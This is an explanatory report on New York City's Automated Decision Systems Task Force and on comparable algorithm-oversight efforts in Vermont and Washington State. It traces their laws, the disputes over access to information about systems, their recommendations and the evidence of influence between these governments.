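# New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force as a model and a warning for other governments

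## New York City's task force: the law, the dispute over access and the 2019 report

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force was a temporary body that advised the city on how to oversee the algorithms its agencies use. The city created it through Local Law 49 of 2018. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed its members in May 2018, and they delivered their only report in November 2019. It was the first task force of its kind in the United States. It drew attention well beyond New York, at first as a model for other cities and states and later, after some members quarreled publicly with the officials running it, as a warning.

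An automated decision system (ADS) is a computerised tool that makes decisions affecting people, or helps officials make them. New York uses such tools to assign students to schools, according to The Verge's *New York City's algorithm task force is fracturing* (April 2019). The city's Administration for Children's Services uses another to identify children who may be at higher risk of violence. That tool has drawn scrutiny because its inputs include neighbourhood and family size, which correlate with a family's social and economic position, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

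### From source code to a study group

James Vacca, a council member from the Bronx, chaired the City Council's technology committee and was serving his last term. Constituents asked him about results that agency algorithms had produced, and he could not answer their questions. In August 2017 he introduced a bill, Int. 1696, covering every agency that used an algorithm to target services, impose penalties or do police work. Each agency would have had to publish the algorithm's source code and let the public test the algorithm.

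*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) reconstructs what happened next. It is a shadow report, a review of an official process by outside organisations, and was published in December 2019 by the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. Richardson directed policy research there and had testified at the Council's hearings, so this is a participant's history, though the dates and the successive versions of the bill are on the public record.

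At a crowded hearing in October 2017, city officials objected that agencies could not feasibly carry out the bill as written. They also thought that publishing code would create a security risk and that people who understood the systems might game them. Most of the public speakers supported the bill. Over the following weeks the Council worked through several drafts. One dropped the source code requirement but would have made the mayor publish a list of every ADS in use, with the purpose of each and the decisions it made or assisted. The mayor would also have had to publish either a plan for releasing technical information or a detailed statement of what prevented its release. The draft also added a task force.

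On 7 December 2017 the sponsors introduced a final version that dropped every disclosure requirement and kept only the task force. The Council passed it 47–0 four days later. De Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became law on 17 January 2018.

Members of the task force spent much of the next year asking for a list like the one the Council had struck out. The statute neither requires such a list nor rules one out. One could argue that the Council decided against a list when it struck it out, but Richardson answers that no city official said at the time that counting the existing systems was outside the task force's job.

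### What Local Law 49 asked for

The Council defined an ADS as "computerized implementations of algorithms", including machine learning and other data processing, "used to make or assist in making decisions". The law applied to systems that affect the public, and only to agencies whose heads the mayor appoints. It gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six matters:

1. criteria for choosing which agency systems the other procedures should cover;
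2. a procedure by which a person affected by a decision could ask for and receive an explanation of it;
3. a procedure for finding out whether a system bears disproportionately on people of a particular race, age, religion, gender, disability, citizenship status or other protected category;
4. a procedure for dealing with the harm where a system does so;
5. a process for publishing enough about each system to let the public assess how it works and how the city uses it;
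6. whether the city could feasibly archive its systems and the data behind them.

This list was ambitious, but the task force had little power to carry it out. The mayor or his designee chose the chair and the members, and the recommendations were not binding. The law gave members no power to demand information from agencies, and its last paragraph exempted disclosures that would break another law, interfere with a police investigation, compromise public safety or reveal proprietary information. The chair could also keep members out of any meeting where such information might come up. The task force therefore depended on the mayor's staff for information about the mayor's agencies.

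Most of the 20 people whom the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) named in its final report came from outside city government. Eleven were from universities, civil rights and advocacy groups, and the technology industry. The other nine were city officials, including all three co-chairs.

### The dispute over access

The members first met in the summer of 2018 and began with the definition of an automated decision system, which they never settled. Read literally, the statute covers a clerk who adds up a spreadsheet column and acts on the total, and city officials said it might even cover calculators. Some members thought such a broad definition would draw attention away from the systems the law was meant for and make any recommendation unworkable. Others wanted to keep it broad. Meredith Whittaker, a member who had co-founded AI Now, argued that whether a tool counts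 depends on its purpose, so a spreadsheet can qualify. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* gives an example that supports her view, a formula that weights the factors in someone's eligibility for benefits.

Defining an automated decision system was difficult, but that explains little of what followed. Members did not need a settled definition to examine a school-assignment algorithm, which fits every definition proposed. They repeatedly asked for examples of the systems the city used, and the outside members thought they could not write sensible criteria without seeing some. Officials replied with concerns about privacy and security, and said it was difficult to tell which tools met the definition.

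The task force had begun work on one way round this, a form called "ADS Cards" that would ask the people who built or ran a system for specific details about it. Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), both academics on the task force, told the technology committee in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* that the city had made the group abandon the cards at the start of 2019, for reasons that "remain unclear".

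Stoyanovich and Barocas gave that testimony at an oversight hearing on 4 April 2019, eleven months into the task force's eighteen-month term. The chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, who ran the Mayor's Office of Operations, told the committee that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems for the public or the members. The co-chairs conceded that the group had no agreed definition and had not reviewed any New York system. According to Stoyanovich and Barocas, the city had suggested only the day before the hearing that it might provide two examples. They accepted that privacy and security mattered, but said that nobody could weigh those concerns against openness "in the abstract", without basic facts about real systems. They asked the Council to press the city for information and, if that failed, to amend the law so that members could demand it.

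A week later AI Now published a partial chart of the systems in use in the city, which it had compiled from press reports and public documents. The task force had no such list.

The public had little more access than the members did. The task force's website appeared in November 2018 with a description and a contact form, but did not list the full membership until February 2019. On 1 March a coalition of advocates and researchers sent a letter, AI Now Institute's *New York City’s Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2019), asking for public engagement to begin at once. In late March the city announced two forums, both at New York Law School in Manhattan. The first took place on 30 April, almost a year after the mayor had appointed the members, and with little advertisement, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019). Invited experts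 had the first two hours, and only task force members could question them. The organisers then cut the hour for public comment by 30 minutes without explanation. Community meetings followed in Queens, Staten Island and the Bronx over the summer, but the task force's website did not announce them. The only notices Richardson could find for the Queens meeting were at the library that hosted it and on a council member's Twitter account.

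### The city's reply

City officials disputed much of this account, and some of their points are valid. The task force's report describes more than a dozen formal meetings, several dozen working sessions, livestreamed forums with published transcripts, and over 400 recommendations from members, experts and the public. It also describes briefings from city agencies and gives details of four, which came from the office that hears appeals against city penalties, the contracts office, the chief privacy officer and the law enforcement bureau of the human rights commission. As the report describes them, none of the four was about an algorithm, though they would have given members useful background on how an agency buys software or how a resident contests a ticket.

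The city has a stronger case on examples. Laura Feyer, a city spokesperson, told MuckRock that the group had reviewed specific cases in transportation, policing, education and emergency management. The report confirms that members saw one example each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments, after officials had worked out a procedure for legal review. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*, from December 2019, seems to conflict with this, reporting that the task force failed to get even basic information about the systems in use. Both accounts can be roughly right, since members had seen nothing by early April and four examples by November, and they never got a list. The report does not name the four systems, so a reader cannot tell how much the members learned from them.

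Albert Fox Cahn made the most serious accusation. He had represented a Muslim civil rights group at some early meetings before leaving to found the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. In Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, he wrote that the city already had "model cards", documents recording a system's intended use and performance, for dozens of systems and kept them from the task force. A city spokesman replied that Cahn had come to three sessions out of several dozen and had "completely misrepresented the facts". The attendance figure is a reason to be cautious about Cahn's model card claim, though the reply that Nextgov printed did not specifically address it. The figure does not weaken the wider complaint about access, which Stoyanovich and Barocas had made under their own names while still serving on the task force.

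Feyer spoke of "an overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations", and the co-chairs also called the recommendations consensus-based. But the task force wrote in the report that, in some cases, consensus "meant adopting more generalized recommendations over alternatives with greater specificity". Some members had wanted the city's new oversight office to have enforcement powers. Some had wanted agencies to report a detailed set of facts about each system, including the rationale for using it and any evaluations. Others disagreed, and the report included neither proposal. The members agreed on a text that nobody would block, but this did not mean they all thought it was enough. One member called the final report "a waste" and a "sad precedent", according to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog. Some critics told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that the report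 did not go far enough.

### The report and Executive Order 50

The central recommendation was a permanent office, which the report calls an "Organizational Structure", to guide agencies' use of ADS. Most of the other recommendations assign tasks to that office. In place of a definition, the task force proposed that the office write guidelines for ranking systems by priority. The guidelines would take account of whether a tool uses machine learning or personal information, how easy it is to explain, and how large and lasting its effects on a person might be. Agencies would start with their highest-priority systems and work down as resources allowed.

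The task force's answers to the law's other questions depend on that ranking or on the same office. Agencies would report information about their top-priority systems to the office and publish it where legal and security review permitted. People who wanted an explanation would use existing complaint channels or a new online portal. Agencies would assess their own systems for bias under protocols that the office had yet to write, and would at least compare outcomes and error rates between the affected groups. If an assessment found unjustified harm, officials would meet promptly and draw up a plan. The task force mostly listed the difficulties of archiving and left that question open.

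The report asked for error rates to be compared between groups, so MuckRock was slightly too harsh in judging that it made no specific recommendations on bias. But the law had called for recommendations on procedures, and the mayor and Council mostly received a list of procedures for somebody else to design.

De Blasio acted on the report's central recommendation the day it came out, 19 November 2019. His Executive Order 50 created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer within the Mayor's Office of Operations. The officer would guide agencies as a "centralized resource" and engage the public, according to the order as quoted by Inside Global Tech. Richardson dismissed the post as a way for the mayor to seem to have done something. Mayor Eric Adams's administration cut the post in 2022 and moved its duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation.

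By 2026 New York had much of what the 2017 drafts contained, and in some respects more. Local Law 35 of 2022 requires every agency to report each year on the tools using machine learning or predictive analytics that make or support its decisions affecting the public. The report for 2025 covers 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022 (Vital City, *AI and the City*, 2026). In November 2025 the Council passed three more bills, together called the GUARD Act. According to the New York City Council (2025), they create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability that can take corrective action, and require it to set minimum standards for agencies and publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before use. The bill creating the office is now Local Law 188 of 2025 (intro.nyc, *Local Laws of 2025*, 2025). But practice has lagged behind. In August 2026 the state comptroller,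 Tom DiNapoli, found that the city had only partially carried out recommendations from 2023 on how it should govern AI (McDonough, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026).

### "Established a model"

In January 2018, before the task force had met, the research institute Data & Society predicted that the group's findings would "likely serve as a national or international model", in a notice preserved in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Local Law 49*. By April 2019, The Verge was reporting that the New York law had "established a model" and that other local governments had since launched similar programmes.

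The article names none of those governments and offers no evidence that any of them had New York in mind. Its claim rests on the order of events, which is weak support. Between 2017 and 2019, legislators across the country were reading the same news stories about biased algorithms and hearing from some of the same national advocacy groups, and legislatures commonly create task forces to study issues. Several task forces would probably have appeared in those years even if Vacca had never introduced his bill.

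Evidence that New York influenced a later law or report could include a citation, copied wording, or the same people serving as members, advisers or witnesses in both places. New York's phrase "computerized implementations of algorithms" is odd enough that its reappearance in another statute would probably not be a coincidence. The New York task force clearly documented one influence on its own work. It states in its report that it modelled its public forums on President Obama's Task Force on 21st Century Policing, after talking to former officials from the Justice Department office concerned. The evidence for Portland, Oregon, is weaker. An official there told Nextgov in 2019 that his city was "looking at" what New York, San Francisco, Oakland and Seattle were doing, which doesn't establish whether Portland took anything from New York in particular.

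A departure from New York's model can also be evidence of its influence. If a legislature gave its own study group the power to demand records and cited New York's trouble getting them as the reason, that would document the influence as much as a copied definition would.

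## Vermont: a task force with its own origin, and a later inventory of state systems

Vermont created its Artificial Intelligence Task Force in May 2018, the same month that de Blasio appointed New York's members. The two groups worked at much the same time and reported two months apart, and writers on AI policy have often discussed them together. Inside Global Tech described them one after the other in May 2020. New America's *In the Absence of Federal Regulation, State and Local Movements are Pushing* (2022) covered New York's task force and Vermont's later legislation in one survey of local efforts. The history of the Vermont bill suggests that Vermont was not following New York, even though its act came four months after Local Law 49.

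### A bill about conscious machines

Brian Cina, a first-term state representative from Burlington, introduced the bill, H.378, early in the 2017 session, months before James Vacca introduced his in New York. Cina wanted a permanent Artificial Intelligence Commission, and his bill defined artificial intelligence by its simulation of consciousness. He told Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, that the commission would write a code of ethics for AI research, work on a test for when an artificial entity had become conscious, look for ways AI could make state government more efficient, and promote Vermont as "a haven for the ethical development of artificial intelligence".

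The executive director of the state Republican Party mocked the bill in his weekly roundup of legislative silliness. But Josh Bongard, an AI researcher at the University of Vermont, thought it "absolutely" worthwhile for legislators to look at AI, though he told the newspaper that nobody needed to worry soon about self-aware machines.

Cina's aims overlapped very little with Vacca's. Vacca started from constituents' questions about agency algorithms, while Cina started from a technology he expected to change quickly and an industry he hoped might settle in Vermont. The bills are most alike where Cina's deals with state government, but even there he was looking for ways to use more AI.

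New York therefore cannot have inspired H.378, but it could have influenced what the bill became. No committee took up H.378 until 24 January 2018, when Local Law 49 was already law. Over the next few weeks, Vermont's legislators turned the permanent commission into a temporary task force, the kind of body New York had just created.

### How the commission became a task force

The House Committee on Energy and Technology reviewed an amendment on 21 February and marked up the bill on 27 February, according to the Vermont Legislature's *H.378 (Act 137)* (2018). The version the House advanced in March provided for a six-member task force that would study the subject for a year. Cina told VTDigger, a Vermont news site, that the original idea had been to attract AI developers to the state, but that "we need to learn more before we go down that road". He also thought AI posed risks, including surveillance,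 mass data collection and violence. Robin Chesnut-Tangerman, a member of the committee, said he felt legislators were "playing catch up" and did not yet know whether they needed to regulate at all.

Neither man gave New York as a reason, and Cina did not mention the city in the slides he showed the committee in January. The witnesses came from Vermont, and none were from New York's city government or AI Now. They were state officials, legislators and their staff, Bongard, a student, the head of the state's social workers' association, and Bruce Duncan of the Terasem Movement Foundation.

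The House committee also heard about a talking robot and self-driving vehicles. Duncan runs a foundation that built Bina48, a talking robotic head meant to simulate a mind from one person's memories and attitudes. Chesnut-Tangerman said he was stunned to learn that this work was going on in Vermont. Joe Segale, from the state transportation agency, asked for legislation in 2019 that would let companies test self-driving vehicles on Vermont's roads.

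The witness list doesn't show what was said, so somebody in the room may have mentioned New York. But the legislators' own explanation is enough to account for the change. They were unsure what AI was being used for in Vermont, and a one-year study would cost less and commit the state to less than a permanent commission. I would need at least one contemporary reference to New York before crediting the city with the change.

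The Senate Committee on Government Operations held four hearings in March and April, and Governor Phil Scott signed the bill as Act 137 on 21 May 2018. The task force had 14 members by the time it reported.

### Act 137 beside Local Law 49

Act 137 is much broader than Local Law 49 and much less detailed. The Vermont Agency of Commerce and Community Development's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* describes the charge as investigating "the field of artificial intelligence" and making recommendations on the responsible growth of the state's technology markets, the use of AI in state government, and state regulation of the field. Only the part about state government overlaps with New York's law. The charge includes nothing like New York's procedures for explaining a decision to the person affected or finding out whether a system is biased.

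Act 137 also divided the appointments among several offices and outside organisations, whereas New York's mayor controlled them. One of Vermont's co-chairs, Brian Bresland, came from the Vermont Society of Engineers, and the executive director of the state's American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had a seat. Vermont's members reported to a committee in each chamber of the legislature, while New York's worked under the mayor whose agencies they were studying.

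The year of study was too short. A 2019 bill, H.16, extended it, according to Chelsea Canada's slides for Vermont legislators, *AI Regulation and AI Government Use* (2025). The members could then meet up to 15 times and had until 15 January 2020 to report.

### What the task force found

The members held all 15 of their allotted meetings and five more for the public. In their final report they identified few AI systems in state government and advised against new regulation for the time being. They proposed a permanent commission and a code of ethics.

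John Cohn, a member who worked at IBM, explained the reluctance to regulate in StateScoop's *Vermont calls for AI ‘code of ethics’*. He thought that regulating algorithms themselves, or how companies do research, could hold back innovation, and that legislators should instead regulate particular applications, such as autonomous vehicles. Eugene Santos Jr., an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, described the proposed commission as an independent agency that would keep state departments from adopting conflicting policies. The members also wanted grants for small AI businesses and more teaching about AI in schools. Like their counterparts in New York, they never agreed on a definition of the technology they were studying.

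Both task forces recommended a permanent body, but Vermont's was already considering one before New York released its report. Bresland had described the commission and the code of ethics as likely recommendations by the time VTDigger (2019) published an article on the task force on 10 November, nine days before New York's release. Both ideas were also in Cina's 2017 bill. The members used European Union guidelines as a model for the content of the draft code.

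Vermont's members knew about New York's task force by the time they finished. Appendix E of their report describes it as an earlier and much narrower inquiry, staffed mostly by officials. "Narrower" is fair, and New York's law did come first, though Cina's bill is older than Vacca's. The remark about officials is doubtful if it refers to the membership, since officials were a minority of New York's members. Vermont's members mentioned New York's task force to point out how theirs differed, and they did not present any of their recommendations as a response to its troubles.

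### Why it found so few systems

Cina told VTDigger that the task force had gaps in its knowledge because companies had nothing to gain by coming forward and might bring regulation on themselves. "Unethical people don't report themselves to the government," he said. He added that he had no current concerns about any specific use of AI in the state.

This is a reasonable explanation for why a study group would miss private-sector systems, but a weaker one for missing the government's own, because a legislature can order state agencies to report what they use. VTDigger's reporter found several public projects for a single article. The state's economic development department was working with Faraday, a Burlington marketing company, to predict who was most likely to move to Vermont and show them advertisements. The transportation agency was helping develop a tool to map road signs from photographs.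 South Burlington had a partner whose app used machine learning to analyse residents' answers to questions about local services. James Duff Lyall, the ACLU director on the task force, also mentioned software that monitored social media for public schools.

None of these resembles the tool that New York's child welfare agency used to identify children at risk, and Vermont may have had fewer systems of that kind. Burlington's police chief said his department was in no hurry to adopt AI. Still, nobody could be confident of the total without asking every agency. Vermont's legislature eventually ordered a list of systems, which members of New York's task force had pressed for but city officials had refused to provide.

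### The 2022 law

The first attempt to act on the report failed. H.921, a bill for a commission and a code of ethics, went to the House Committee on Energy and Technology on 11 February 2020 and died there, according to LegiScan's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Commission and code of ethics* (2020). H.920, a companion bill on the task force's economic proposals, moved to the commerce committee two days later and also died, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

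In 2021 legislators tried again with H.263, on how the state develops, buys and uses automated decision systems. The Vermont Legislature lists committee sessions on the bill in April and May 2021, including one with an economist from the University of Vermont, although The Markup, a news site, later wrote that the bill had gone without a hearing. Legislators passed a different bill, H.410, with Cina as its lead sponsor. Scott approved it on 24 May 2022 as Act 132, and it took effect on 1 July.

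Maruri (2022), in *Vermont Bill Could Create a Permanent AI Commission*, traced the commission in H.410 to a recommendation by Vermont's own task force. John Dooley, a former task force member, and Robbie Adler of Faraday testified on the bill, according to the Vermont Legislature's *H.410 (Act 132)* (2022).

The final act replaced the commission, which New America was still describing in June 2022, with an advisory council and a Division of Artificial Intelligence inside the Agency of Digital Services, which runs the state's technology. The division must propose a code of ethics for state government, update it every year and recommend laws to the legislature. It also reviews the inventory, checking among other things whether any system affects residents' constitutional or legal rights, according to the codified text on the legal website FindLaw.

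The secretary of digital services appoints the division's director, and the secretary's agency compiles the inventory that the division reviews. The division is therefore less independent than the agency Santos had described. It is closer to the algorithms officer whom de Blasio placed in his own Office of Operations, but governments often put new duties inside existing departments, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Vermont copied New York.

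The inventory must cover every automated decision system that state government develops, employs or procures. According to the text on FindLaw, the act defines such a system as any algorithm, with or without AI, that relies on "data-based analytics" and either makes a government decision or helps an official make one. It distinguishes systems that make final decisions without human intervention from those that inform a human decision maker.

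Vermont's definition matches the wording of a bill that Washington State legislators introduced in 2019, including the division into "final" and "support" systems. It does not use New York's phrase "computerized implementations of algorithms." Two drafters would be very unlikely to arrive at the same language independently, so the copied text documents Washington's influence on Vermont. The idea of an inventory was also under discussion in New York. In November 2019, council member Peter Koo proposed annual reports on every agency system. The Council's technology committee held a hearing on his bill in January 2020 and then deferred it. Vermont's legislators could have known of Koo's bill, but they did not take their text from it.

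The Vermont Agency of Digital Services has since produced an inventory report that includes a chart of the systems. Vermont got the kind of list from its agencies that New York's task force had asked for, but more than two years after Vermont's own task force disbanded.

The future of the advisory council was less settled. The law required it to consider whether it should end on a certain date and whether the division needed further tasks, and the Vermont AI Council (2025) addressed both questions in a report to the legislature. By then its members were mostly concerned with generative AI, which had barely come up in the 2018 debates. In May 2026 Scott created another temporary body by executive order, the Vermont Artificial Intelligence Economic Taskforce. Weinstein (2026) reported that the taskforce's work could lead the state government to adopt more AI, an aim of Cina's original bill.

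## Washington State: bills to regulate, then a workgroup to study

Vermont's legislators copied their definition from House Bill 1655, which five Washington representatives sponsored in 2019. Like James Vacca in New York, the sponsors set out to regulate agencies' systems, not just study them.

A House committee rewrote the bill that February. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1655* (2019) would have required the state's chief information officer, who oversees agencies' technology, to list by December 2020 every ADS that state agencies were using, developing or buying. The list would have covered each system's vendor and data, any independent testing for bias, and how a person could contest a decision. The state's chief privacy officer would then have written rules for agencies, and Washington's anti-discrimination law would have applied to the systems.

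The rewritten bill refers once to an "algorithmic accountability report", but no other provision requires one. The phrase is probably left over from a stricter draft. In the bill's only finding, legislators described Washington as a technology leader and did not mention New York. HB 1655 died in committee, according to *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state (UPDATED)* (The Nexus of Privacy, 2023) by Jon Pincus, a former Microsoft manager who took part in much of what followed.

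### Senate Bill 5116

Senator Bob Hasegawa, a Seattle Democrat, tried again in January 2021 with a bill centred on the accountability report. The Washington State Legislature's *Establishing guidelines for government procurement and use of automated decision systems* (2021) would have required an agency to write this report before building, buying or using an ADS, describing the system's purpose, data, any testing for bias, likely effects on civil rights and cost. The chief information officer would have posted the report, taken public comment for at least 30 days, and then approved the system, refused it or changed the rules for its use. Agencies already running a system would have had until 1 January 2022 to comply or switch it off.

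To win approval, an agency would, at a minimum, have had to tell people that it was using the system on them, explain decisions in terms a layperson could understand, and offer an appeal that a human would decide within 20 days. Vendors would have had to open their systems and data to independent testing.

The bill would also have banned some uses. Agencies could not have used a system that discriminated against people on grounds such as race or disability, let a system make a final decision about someone's legal rights without human intervention, or let one trigger a weapon. The bill would also have banned "artificial intelligence-enabled profiling" in public places and in decisions with legal effects. This meant using software to infer things like a person's character, religion or immigration status. The chief information officer would have published an inventory of every agency's systems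 and audited agencies each year, and people harmed by a violation could have sued for a court order.

Hasegawa's bill set out procedures for explaining decisions and finding bias, whereas New York's task force could only recommend such procedures. The bill also gave an official the power to stop an agency from using a system.

### Objections and the sponsor's answer

At a Senate hearing on 20 January 2021, the police and the technology industry objected mainly to how broad the definition was. James McMahan of the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs thought the bill would cover "most if not all" of the state crime lab's work, including DNA and fingerprint analysis. Vicki Christophersen, a lobbyist for the Internet Association, mentioned red light cameras. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5116* (2021), neither testified outright against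 the bill, and the summary of this testimony includes agreement with the bill's goals.

They were right that the bill was broad. It covered any software that aided a decision affecting a resident's "welfare or rights", though it excluded calculators and spreadsheets by name. But for many of these systems, it would have required a report and a review, and a crime lab could have kept analysing DNA once it had approval.

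Cities worried more about workload and cost. The Association of Washington Cities' *Senate looks to create new requirements for automated decision systems* (January 2022) listed the staff time needed to review existing systems, the higher cost of new ones, reports that the state would not pay for, and greater exposure to lawsuits. The association also objected that a state agency would impose rules on local governments without consulting them. But it overstated the bill when it told its members that agencies could not use any system "that may impact an individual".

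Hasegawa blamed the technology industry. "The big obstacle is corporate influence in our governmental processes," he told Feathers (2022) in *Why It's So Hard to Regulate Algorithms*. He added that the affected communities almost unanimously wanted the problem fixed. Industry did lobby against bills like his in several states. But his explanation leaves out the cities and, by 2022, the governor's staff, who had practical reasons to resist a law their agencies would have to carry out.

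### From a bill to a budget clause

On 5 February 2021, three senators on the State Government and Elections Committee voted to send a revised SB 5116 to the Ways and Means Committee, which handles spending. The revision gave agencies another year to make existing systems comply. The bill did not advance further that year. A partial official estimate put its cost at $8.5 million over the first two years, according to Pincus.

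Legislators instead put a clause in the state budget, SB 5092, giving the chief information officer $12,000 to convene a workgroup on the subject. The budget became law on 18 May 2021, according to AGORA's *Washington SB 5092 (2021-22), Sec 151* (2021).

Feathers wrote that legislators created the workgroup after a bill failed in 2020, whereas Pincus credited Hasegawa's 2021 bill, SB 5116. The wording of the budget clause supports Pincus. The clause limits its definition of an ADS to algorithms that cause one resident "to be treated differently than another", a limit found in the revised SB 5116 but not in HB 1655. It also covers whether systems "improperly advantage or disadvantage" residents, a phrase that also appears in the revised bill's findings. Feathers may have had HB 1655 in mind, since a Washington bill can carry over into a second year.

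New York's legislators had also cut a demanding bill down to a study, but no document connects the two events. The findings in HB 1655 and SB 5116 as introduced do not mention New York, and neither does the official summary of the 2021 testimony. One supporter called SB 5116 the first bill of its kind in the country. Washington's legislators had an expensive bill, agencies that were unsure what it covered, and a cheap alternative, which is enough to explain what they did. The two legislatures most likely reached similar compromises independently, under similar pressures.

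### The workgroup

The budget clause required seats for four state agencies, at least two researchers and at least five representatives of groups vulnerable to algorithmic bias. Katy Ruckle, the state's chief privacy officer, chaired the workgroup. The Office of the Chief Information Officer's *Automated Decision Making Systems Workgroup Charter* (2021) allowed her to set the agendas and add members, and required a quorum of 60% for votes. Of the 28 people on the final list, 19 represented state agencies, a much larger share than officials had held in New York.

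But the clause also named three systems, used in child welfare, prisons and hospital admissions, and required the workgroup to choose one and show how its recommendations would apply to that system. New York's task force had no such assignment. The members chose the Washington Offender Needs Evaluation (WA ONE), which the Department of Corrections uses to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. About 27,000 adults have a WA ONE classification at any time. The classification determines how closely officers supervise people in the community, and affects which programmes prisoners join and sometimes where the state holds them.

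The department took 15.5 hours of staff time to answer a list of questions drafted by the ACLU of Washington. It told the members that the system used 106 items of information about each person, including criminal history, family and leisure time, and that the public could not examine the algorithm.

In the Office of the Chief Information Officer's *Automated Decision-Making Systems Workgroup Report* (2021), the members printed the answers in full and assessed them bluntly. The vendor treated the algorithm as proprietary, so even the department had only limited access to it. The department had said the system went through initial checks for bias, but any checks by the vendor were unpublished. WA ONE scored 0.72 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The members concluded that testing for bias had been inadequate and that the limited evidence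 already pointed to possible disparities.

They made seven recommendations in December 2021:

1. rank systems by priority, so that agencies spend most effort on the ones that matter most;
2. assess new systems for bias, inaccuracy and risks to people's rights as part of buying them;
3. assess existing systems that have legal effects on people, if they process data on a large scale or substantially affect rights;
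4. be open about how the state buys, develops, tests and uses such systems;
5. adopt a framework for deciding which uses to prohibit;
6. monitor or audit systems for discrimination while they are in use;
7. train staff about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much.

These are less demanding than SB 5116. Legislators had asked when the state should prohibit a system, and the members replied that the state should find a way to decide. On other points they became bolder as they worked. The draft in WaTech's *Automated Decision Systems (ADS) Workgroup Meeting Notes* (2021) for 7 October would have applied the purchasing review only to systems that profile people or predict their behaviour, while the final version covers every new system. (WaTech is the state's technology agency.)

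The members never agreed on which systems the definition covered. Some wanted to include any tool with a formula, even an Excel spreadsheet, while others feared that trivial systems would crowd out the serious ones. SB 5116 as introduced had excluded spreadsheets, but the definition in the budget clause did not. Supporters of a broad definition relied on the priority ranking to keep agencies from wasting effort on harmless tools. New York's members had also argued over how broad the definition should be.

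### The rejected survey

The ACLU of Washington also proposed that the workgroup survey state agencies about the systems they used. The members rejected the idea, according to Feathers, who relied on the workgroup's public minutes. "We thought it was a simple ask," Jennifer Lee, an ACLU member of the workgroup, told him. Legislators had kept asking her which systems the state used, and she could not tell them.

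The minutes from October and November give no reason for the rejection. By 7 October the agency members had finished a more modest task, looking for agencies willing to have a system reviewed or to comment on the ACLU's questions. According to WaTech's notes, on 21 October members discussed an annual list of software applications that agencies already submitted. They noted that the list might not show which applications were automated decision systems, and that they could recommend a separate inventory. They did not include one in the final report.

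Workload is a plausible reason. At 15.5 hours per system, answering the full set of questions for a hundred systems would have taken months of staff time. But workload is a poor reason for refusing to collect names and purposes, which would have taken far less time. As a result, the workgroup advised the state to rank its systems without knowing how many there were.

### What the workgroup took from New York

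New York's influence on the workgroup is well documented, unlike its influence on the bills. Pincus, who joined as a volunteer researcher, thought New York's task force had been "a disaster" and hesitated to take part in another. He wrote that Richardson's shadow report, with its advice for other task forces and for advocates, proved "hugely valuable". He and María Angel of the University of Washington led the drafting of the workgroup's survey of laws elsewhere. The published survey summarises Local Law 49, the New York task force's recommendations and Richardson's advice. The members also cite AI Now's chart of New York's systems in the first footnote of the main text.

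Other members seem to have used the shadow report too, since one of the workgroup's guiding principles matches its wording too closely to be an accident. The principles, a list of goals to which the ACLU's members contributed, include a test of whether a system helps in "fulfilling the agency's mission and societal goals". Richardson had asked about a system's value in "fulfilling the agency's mission and societal needs or interests".

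Her advice to budget for paying members from outside government and hiring independent experts came too late, because legislators had already set the workgroup's budget at $12,000. The requirement to examine a real system would have solved New York's biggest problem, but legislators did not cite New York as a reason for it.

Pincus reported that Washington's agency members did not stonewall and were candid about their limits. He was not a neutral observer, and his account is slightly too favorable. WaTech's notes for 28 October show that members found the corrections department's further answers on bias testing unclear. Pincus also described a consensus on the guiding principles, but according to the report, the members did not fully agree on them. Still, Washington's members published a detailed critique of a named system within months, which New York's never did.

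### The bill's return and the inventory

Hasegawa rewrote SB 5116 around the workgroup's advice. The new version, described in the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5116* (2022), turned most of the seven recommendations into minimum standards, gave agencies until 2025 to report on existing systems and moved the reviews to an 11-member board. The workgroup's members had agreed on general aims, but they did not agree on a law with deadlines. At the hearing on 31 January 2022, Pincus and several other members testified for the bill and Ruckle testified against it. The governor's office also opposed it, warning that it could endanger systems the state depended on.

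The committee dropped the bill from its agenda on 7 February, according to *What are Automated Decision Systems* (Pincus and Ruckle, 2022). Much as they had in 2021, legislators then replaced the bill with a budget clause, this time to pay for an inventory by the end of the year. Governor Jay Inslee vetoed the clause. He told WaTech to write guidance and compile a preliminary inventory by 30 November 2023, without extra money.

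WaTech collected the information by adding a question to the annual list of applications that the workgroup had discussed (WaTech, 2023). At a hearing in February 2023, Hasegawa called the early results "dismal", and most agencies had apparently not responded. The published list has 30 systems, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *2022 Inventory of Washington State Automated Decision-making Systems*. That is probably an undercount if so many agencies ignored the question. WaTech also wrote the guidance Inslee had ordered, *ADS Procurement Guidance* (2023), which draws on the workgroup's recommendations.

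That 2023 hearing was on SB 5356, Hasegawa's next bill. By Pincus's count, 790 people and organisations registered support and 19 registered opposition, but the opponents included the governor's office, WaTech and two technology trade groups. The estimated cost had risen to $23 million over two years. Hasegawa offered the governor's office a version that moved nearly all of the bill's contents into a statement of intent with no legal force, and got no reply. The committee let the bill lapse two days after the hearing.

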